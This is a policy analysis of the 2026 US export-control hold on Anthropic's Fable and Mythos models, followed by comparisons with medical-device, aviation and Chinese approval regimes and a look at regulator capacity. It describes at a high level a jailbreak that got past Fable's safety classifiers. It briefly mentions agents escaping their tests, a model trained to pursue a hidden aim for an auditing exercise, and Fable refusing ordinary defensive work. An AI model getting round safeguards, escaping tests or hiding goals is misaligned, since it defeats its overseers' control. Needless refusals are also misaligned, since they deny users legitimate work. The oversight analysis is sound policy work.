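David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of talks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness" and reports that the government had told Anthropic to regard Fable as the first test of the June order.

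Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that recalling every product with such a flaw would stop all new releases in the industry. A source close to the company denied that it ever refused to fix anything. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection.

Anthropic admits it told officials that the finding was minor, which they may well have taken as a refusal. But in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that nothing on the public record shows who is right. A dated notice describing the flaw and what would count as fixing it would have left much less to dispute.

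### What the bypass revealed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including one from China, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the bypass only let through requests within that margin.

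Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but several outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 security leaders signed an open letter urging the government to reverse its decision. They argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models could do the same things (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Alex Stamos, who organised the letter and used to run security at Facebook, said in an interview that Amazon had not claimed to have unlocked Mythos's exceptional ability to search a huge program for hours and combine the flaws it finds into a working attack (Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026)).

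According to Fox Business, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. The officials have published no evidence for this. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

The officials still had reason to worry. Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for the public, so a safe release depended on Fable's safeguards. If Amazon could get past some of them within two days of launch, somebody else might get past the rest. That risk justified an urgent investigation, but it was a weaker reason to withdraw Fable from everybody before the investigation had begun, because extensive earlier testing had not found a general bypass.

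It also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design, and only chosen partners could use it, so a bypass in Fable revealed little about it. A likelier reason is that officials distrusted the partner list. Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Officials may have used one order to address two separate worries.

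### How the hold ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had judged the safeguards appropriate and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed offline. Other agencies had cleared it, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

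The Commerce Department removed the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

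Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier against the reported technique. CyberScoop reports that it blocks the technique 99.9% of the time, but Anthropic's announcement gives the figure as "over 99%". An attacker making a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a block rate of 99%, and about a 10% chance at 99.9%. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

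The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not say how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much the improvement disrupts users' work. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable refused ordinary defensive work.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

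OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI gave it first to a small group of partners. The government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the process was not quite optimal. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

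The government issued no order to OpenAI, and the delay was shorter than Fable's. It also came before launch, so no customer lost a product they were using. In those respects it was the better of the two holds. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the scheme was voluntary.

A person familiar with the Anthropic decision had already told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument, saying that officials decide what a frontier model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public may have it, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other.

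Officials have described the system in much the same way. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). This is in effect licensing, but companies have no application to file and no decision to contest. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily.

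### Who judged the danger, and how

It is unclear who assessed the danger before the letter went out. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. The demand to take the models down came less than a day after Amazon's warning. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the rules did not require it.

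CAISI tested Fable's safeguards at some point, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the withdrawal necessary. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account, because officials had recently told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

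Anthropic had to guess which report the officials were relying on. Amazon's findings could count as the plausible indications that German officials need before they act, but a company can't refute a document that officials have only described to it. Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations, the names of the people who prepared them, and the results of the same test on other models. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

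The standard was just as unclear. The official who spoke to Axios said that only Mythos-level models were a national security threat. That is a rule about the underlying model's capability, but the evidence concerned a gap in Fable's safeguards that gave access to much lesser abilities. During the talks, officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that unattainable with present methods. Officials eventually accepted a classifier that sometimes fails, so the requirement had either changed or never been settled. Stamos contrasts this with the grounding of an aircraft, where Boeing knows why the regulator grounded it and what would get it flying again.

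Anthropic could have made a good case in court. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that people who use a model over the internet receive its answers but never see its weights, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exported anything. The government might reply that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, but export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies three times that remote access to software was not an export. The rule Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, whereas his order covered every foreign person worldwide.

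Such a case could have hurt Anthropic even if the company won, since it was preparing to go public and was already suing the Pentagon. One of its customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. The controls ended a week later, before a court had fully tested them.

Without a clear standard, it is also hard to rule out political motives. Stamos offers a charitable explanation, that officials panicked about something they did not fully understand, and an uncharitable one, that they wanted to punish a disfavoured company. Sacks denies any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The hold on GPT-5.6 is some evidence against the uncharitable explanation, because OpenAI had to wait too, even though it was on better terms with the White House. But only Anthropic received an order, and officials never showed that only its model could do what Amazon had reported.

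### Whether the hold worked

The new classifier is weak evidence that the hold worked. It blocks a technique that, on the available evidence, gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic could also have trained it while Fable stayed online, perhaps sending all security-related requests to an older model in the meantime. Stamos believed that the company had already adjusted its safeguards by June 16, two weeks before the controls ended. The shutdown may have stopped someone from finding a worse bypass that month and using it in an attack, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Fortune (2026) judged that the models' return largely restored the situation of two weeks earlier, apart from Anthropic's closer cooperation with the White House.

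The withdrawal harmed defenders, but probably less than the open letter implied. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, and developers had patched only 97 of them. Finding more flaws was therefore not the main difficulty, although a strong model can also help write patches. The early timing also limited the damage. Stamos noted that few companies had become dependent on Fable within a week, whereas suddenly losing Opus 4.8 would have brought down systems around the world.

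The withdrawal may do lasting damage to trust in American models. Nolan quotes French and British politicians who concluded that their countries could lose essential technology overnight. Stamos expects companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and in the week after the shutdown the Chinese company Z.ai published one that came close to Opus 4.8 on many programming tasks. If customers move to such models, a measure meant to control dangerous abilities will have driven them towards products that no government can recall.

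Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. Developers would use the scale to decide how urgently to respond, but a government would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model off the market.

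## What existing approval systems show: medical devices, aircraft and China's filing rules

Lutnick's department improvised a licence for Fable in a day. For decades, American regulators have decided which medical devices and aircraft may enter service, and since 2023 China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment. These systems show what regulators can judge before release and what they tend to miss.

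### How AI medical devices get permission

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's AI list in September 2026. Most of them help radiologists read scans.

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the AI devices then listed had come through 510(k). A new kind of device with no predicate goes through a slower process called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

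*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 devices from 2024. The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo. About a third of the predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) did not use machine learning, so the FDA was often comparing an AI product with conventional equipment. Only 29% of the public summaries gave both sensitivity (how many sick patients the device catches) and specificity (how many healthy ones it clears). FDA Law Blog counts 253 AI devices for the same year, so these percentages may not hold for all of them.

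This comparison is weak because the predicate itself may never have been tested on patients, and the new device can then serve as a predicate for the next one.

### What happened to the devices afterwards

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, and only three of those trials mainly measured something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, so it probably missed some trials. The FDA usually doesn't ask whether a device helps patients live longer, and a program can find more tumours without doing so.

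*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation.

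The evidence that clinical studies prevent recalls is weaker than it first appears. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, report that makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But makers also recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, against 2.1% of software sold by itself. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that never checks its product may not find the faults that would lead to a recall.

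Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, so the company would have to justify keeping its product on the market. A one-year clearance for the companion persona would give the company a strong reason to finish the study of teenagers' depression, which nobody can complete before launch.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a scanner better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. The agency's current guidance on these plans dates from August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

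The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. First, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. Second, it explains how it will develop and test each one, including what results count as a pass. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. It can then make those changes without asking the FDA again. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the government may seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

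Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through such an update. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data its developers had not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in each subgroup of patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*).

The FDA also guards against gradual drift. A rival that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since updated. Plans were still uncommon in 2024, when Almarie and colleagues found them in 28 of 168 summaries.

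A plan for the persona could let the company retrain the filter that detects suicidal messages, as long as every new version passed the same tests. It would not cover opening the persona to 12-year-olds or letting it send messages at midnight. But the tests in a plan catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, could have passed such tests.

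### Generative AI and mental health

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. An evaluator can count the mistakes of a program that looks for lung nodules, but a therapy chatbot is harder to test because a patient can type anything into it and get a different answer each time. According to DHInsights, the FDA accepts that its methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for generative AI.

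In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on an alternative modelled on how doctors qualify. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by letting the device run alongside doctors without affecting their decisions. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

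The comparison with doctors is flawed because a language model may do brilliantly in an exam and then make a mistake no human candidate would. An examiner can assume that a person who passes a hard paper on drug interactions also knows not to prescribe to a patient who isn't there, but can't assume this of a language model. The clinical stage is therefore more important for a chatbot than for a doctor.

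Another idea in the paper would help when one firm builds a device on another's model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about it, which the agency could consult when reviewing the device. MedTech Dive compares this to an existing arrangement for drug ingredients, under which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

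The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has proposed this before but been reluctant to do it in practice. The FDA, one of the world's most experienced product regulators, is still working out how to test chatbots. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it sets no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments, and they conflict.

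The FDA's advisers found the subject just as hard. In November 2025 the agency asked them about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with depression (Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025)). When officials asked about children instead, all 11 members fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," the chair, cardiologist Ami Bhatt, said, according to Law360. The FDA had not yet authorised any AI device for mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*.

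Bhatt had opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of generally available AI tools. A chatbot that claims to treat depression is a medical device, but a companion that claims only to be a friend is not, even if the same lonely teenager uses both. Companies know this, and a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive describes most generative health products as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". If the FDA demands a year-long trial of therapy chatbots but none for companions, companies will have a good reason to offer depressed teenagers companions instead.

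### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has instead allowed an AI to do a narrow task under close supervision. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Physicians review the next 400 decisions afterwards, then check a weekly sample.

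The samples are small but reasonable for acne software. If the physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Those limits would be alarming for heart drugs, but the acne software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, so most mistakes would mean a rash or a month of ineffective treatment.

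The physicians see the prescription but not what happens to the patient, so the pilot also needs a way to collect reports of bad reactions. It also needs an error rate at which the software goes back to closer supervision. With those two additions, the persona's developer could use the same design. Counsellors could review the persona's replies to suicidal users before they are sent, then soon afterwards, and later check only a sample. The first stage would be expensive because counsellors would have to work overnight, when a teenager in distress can't wait until morning for a reply.

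### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of airliner before it may carry passengers, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to do most of the checking and to approve designs and test results on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such people when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to agree, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by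 2.5 degrees on the reading of a single sensor.

On October 29, 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The investigations found that the FAA had approved MCAS without understanding it. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but the certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

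Boeing also had reasons to make the feature look minor. The House transportation committee's report (2020) quotes notes from a 2013 meeting at which staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing system. The committee also found that 39% of the FAA's authorised representatives at Boeing who answered a 2016 company survey had felt possible undue pressure.

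A company might likewise describe Robin's midnight messages as a small addition to its notifications. A rule that triggers review based on what a feature does would catch that, but one reviewer also needs to know about all the changes together. If one official knows about the memory, another about the messages and a third about the age limit, none of them will see that the chatbot has become a companion for children. An AI regulator will probably have to rely on developers' own testers, as the FAA did. The regulator then needs to know about every change to a feature the testers have already passed, and the testers need protection from their managers.

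The FAA also failed after the first crash, when it had much better evidence. Its analysis in late 2018 estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day. The United States was among the last countries to follow, and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. Congress then required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems, and required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

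The case shows that an approval can remain in force after the facts it was based on have changed, and that passengers and pilots will still trust it. It isn't an argument against certification as such, which is probably part of the reason large American airlines had gone nearly a decade without a fatal crash.

### China's assessment and filing system

Under China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate, and is reliable and transparent enough.

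The company first tests its own model. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with details of its training data, its list of blocked words and its test questions. Officials test the model with their own questions and pass the file to the national office, which issues a filing number. A company that builds an app on a model already on the register can usually use a simpler provincial registration. By the end of March 2025, the administration had accepted 346 services, up from 302 three months earlier.

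A Chinese national standard published in April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, which gives an idea of the pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

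The last two marks are a good idea because they penalise a model for being too cautious as well as too permissive. The 90% mark is crude. If the questions were spread evenly over 31 categories, a model could give a bad answer to every question in three of them and still pass, and for the persona, one of those three might be self-harm.

Companies don't always learn why they failed. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company saying that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company talked to its competitors, guessed what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. American developers made a similar complaint about the June 2026 holds.

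Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems, not the catastrophes that worry most supporters of precaution. Official guidance discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control but isn't binding. The researchers recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers commit in advance to what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. China seems able to run such tests. A government-affiliated institute examined 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two high-risk, partly because of how well they helped amateurs produce attack code.

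The measures apply to services for the public in China, so they don't cover companies' internal experiments and do little about foreigners who download a Chinese model's weights. A government that decides which chatbots the public may use can also use that procedure to suppress criticism, as China's does by design. This is the strongest reason for a democracy not to copy the content rules, but it isn't a reason to reject the two-sided refusal test.

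China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots come closer to regulating the companion persona than any American law does. The Cyberspace Administration published the original draft in December 2025, covering services that imitate a human personality and engage with users emotionally. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor, and have a human take over when a user talked of suicide. It would also have prohibited companies from aiming to replace users' social lives or make users dependent.

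The draft required a company to carry out a security assessment when it launched such a feature or added one to an existing product, and again when the service reached a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Robin would therefore have needed an assessment in April, when the chatbot became a friend, even though the underlying model had not changed. The company does the assessment itself and reports to the provincial office, so it may overlook problems it would prefer not to find. The draft also did not say how to measure dependence, which is hard to distinguish from enthusiasm in a short test.

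### Whether AI can have an FDA

In May, Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs, which get the FDA's strictest review. The agency normally requires large patient trials for a new drug but rarely for an AI medical device, so anyone who proposes an FDA for AI should specify whether they mean its drug review or its device review.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They count compulsory experiments, as well as the licence, as part of approval regulation. They argue that such regulation, if applied simply, fits frontier models badly for four reasons. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms. The harms may spread from place to place instead of staying with the user. Responsibility is divided among the firms that train, adapt and sell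 a model.

A drug company applies to sell one molecule at a set dose for a particular disease. The molecule it sells is the same one it tested, and doctors can measure its effect, such as a fall in patients' blood pressure. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, its developer changes it every few weeks, and there is no comparable measure of whether it works. Many narrow AI features are much more like drugs in these respects.

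| Product | Defined use | Stable composition | Measurable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that looks for lung nodules | Yes | Yes, or changes under an agreed plan | Yes, for accuracy |
| Utah's acne prescriber | Yes | If the state controls updates | Mostly |
| Companion persona | Partly, as users decide what to talk about | Only if the company freezes it | Yes for replies about suicide, slowly for depression |
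| General-purpose model | No | No | Only for particular abilities, such as hacking |

Drug approval also leaves more uncertainty than the comparison can suggest. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a disease it was never tested on. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA manages these problems by monitoring drugs after approval. An AI regulator could do the same for the persona, whose users are easier to monitor than people who take painkillers at home.

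Other proposals adapt approval to the general model itself. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the very largest projects, one before training and one before release, with monitoring afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) borrows from several agencies. A developer would deal with the regulator at each stage of development, as drug companies do, to reduce surprises at the end. Like the owner of a nuclear power station, it would also need one permit to build and another to operate, and would have to install protections against accidents, such as keeping a dangerous model off outside networks.

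The gate before training addresses one of the objections, because it covers the period when agents escaped from their tests in 2026, but it doesn't solve the problem of the undefined product. A regulator would be judging a model that doesn't exist yet at the first gate, and would still have to choose which of countless uses to test at the second. It could reasonably test for a few catastrophic abilities and leave the rest to reviews of individual features.

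Slow review is harder to fix. Mark and Scher consider administrative delay the largest legal obstacle to approval regulation, and say that an AI scheme would need to be more agile than earlier ones. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 on June 26. If it had submitted the model for review that day, and the review had taken 162 days, the FDA's median for AI devices in 2024, the decision would have come on December 5. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

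A regulator could shorten the wait by approving plans for future changes, but a plan has to describe those changes, and developers often can't predict what a new frontier model will be able to do. They can usually predict what a companion persona or an image editor will be able to do, because they decide whether to add memory, open the app to children or allow photographs of real people. They can also specify the tests for each of these changes before they write the code.

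Supporters of approval can also point to drug regulation to answer the complaint that nobody knows how to test AI. When Congress first required drug companies to prove that their products worked, in 1962, carefully controlled trials were still far from routine. Companies learned to run them because they could not sell new drugs otherwise. An approval requirement may similarly lead companies to study how chatbots affect teenagers, which no company needs to do now. But Congress gave the FDA a reasonably clear idea of what a working drug does for a patient, while legislators would first have to decide what a companion chatbot must not do to a child.

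## The staff, access and equipment a regulator needs

An AI regulator could have all the FDA's legal powers and still have to rely on a company's own account of what its model does. Whether the regulator can judge the model for itself is largely a factual question, because an outsider can list what the work requires and, for most items, check whether the regulator has them.

| What a regulator needs | What an outsider can check |
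|---|---|
| People who can build tests and criticise other people's | Whether the staff have published tests of their own |
| Access to models before release, and to versions used only inside the company | Whether a law or contract guarantees it, for how long, and with the safeguards off |
| Computing power and secure test environments | The computing budget, and whether agents have ever got out |
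| Security clearances | How many reviewers can read classified findings today |
| Specialists in the harm concerned | Whether a biologist, security expert or child psychologist signs that part of the review |
| Incident data | Who must report to the regulator, about what, and how soon |
| Authority to publish | Whether anyone else can edit or block a report |

Skilled people can fail because they lack access. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what it was. The three teams that could examine the model itself and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts as a customer does, failed.

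Companies mostly decide what reviewers see. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. They propose replacing these arrangements with agreements that last several years and also cover unreleased systems that a company uses internally. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

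METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026). It could use the model for ten business days and read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one member of staff. METR ran only a few tests itself, so most of the numbers came from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text.

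Reviewers of the most capable models also need security clearances, which can take months to obtain, so a regulator has to apply for them well before a 30-day review begins. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They want rules on what is public, confidential or classified to be in place before there is a classified finding, because officials tend to classify more without set limits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff.

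None of this would help the regulator much in assessing the companion persona. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI's agreements with developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An expert on those subjects may know no more than any other adult about how a chatbot that acts devoted affects a 14-year-old. The regulator would need a child psychologist with time to design a study, preferably one who has treated teenagers attached to such products.

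According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), President Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Those reports wouldn't cover an AI persona that makes teenagers lonelier, so its reviewers would need reports from doctors, schools and parents.

A regulator may also lose the authority to publish. In June, after newspapers reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its work as possible, and pointed out that it had revealed serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI has since published an assessment (listed by NIST) of GLM-5.2, a model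 Z.ai released on June 16. But Z.ai and the developer of Kimi K3, which CAISI assessed with AISI, are both Chinese, so officials may have restricted only what CAISI publishes about American models.

### Four regulators compared

CAISI is small for the work the US government has given it. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, a third of which comes from a loan. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each post, including overheads, plus money for contractors and computing. At those rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $1 million of computing. For comparison, OpenAI used 200,000 hours of computing in part of its search for jailbreaks in Astra, which would cost $600,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

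The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, in a request it prepared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI needs $26 million a year, and that a version able to do everything in the government's AI plan needs $84 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, thinks the figure is close to $100 million. It also reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

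The table compares CAISI with two other AI bodies and the FDA, an ordinary sector regulator. They publish different figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| | CAISI | AISI | AI Office | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | — | — | More than 125 in 2025 | About 19,000 before cuts of some 3,500 in 2025 |
| Technical staff working on AI | — | More than 100 in 2025 | — | — |
| Annual budget | About $15 million | About £66 million | — | $6.8 billion requested for 2026 |
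| Pay limit for experts | $195,200 on the ordinary scale | £145,000 in job advertisements of 2025 | EU staff scales | $400,000 under a special law |
| Computing | — | Priority use of national supercomputers | — | — |
| Access to products before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | No general right, though it can inspect models on the market | Compulsory for most new medical devices |

AISI has nearly six times CAISI's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on AISI. The AI Office employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. In 2025 it sought contractors to help test for dangerous capabilities, at a cost of about €9 million.

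The FDA's figures cover food, drugs and tobacco as well as devices, so they are a poor guide to its capacity for AI. The most important figure for each regulator is the number of people who can run and criticise a test, because it limits how many releases the regulator can review. The table gives that figure only for AISI.

### What it costs to hire the experts

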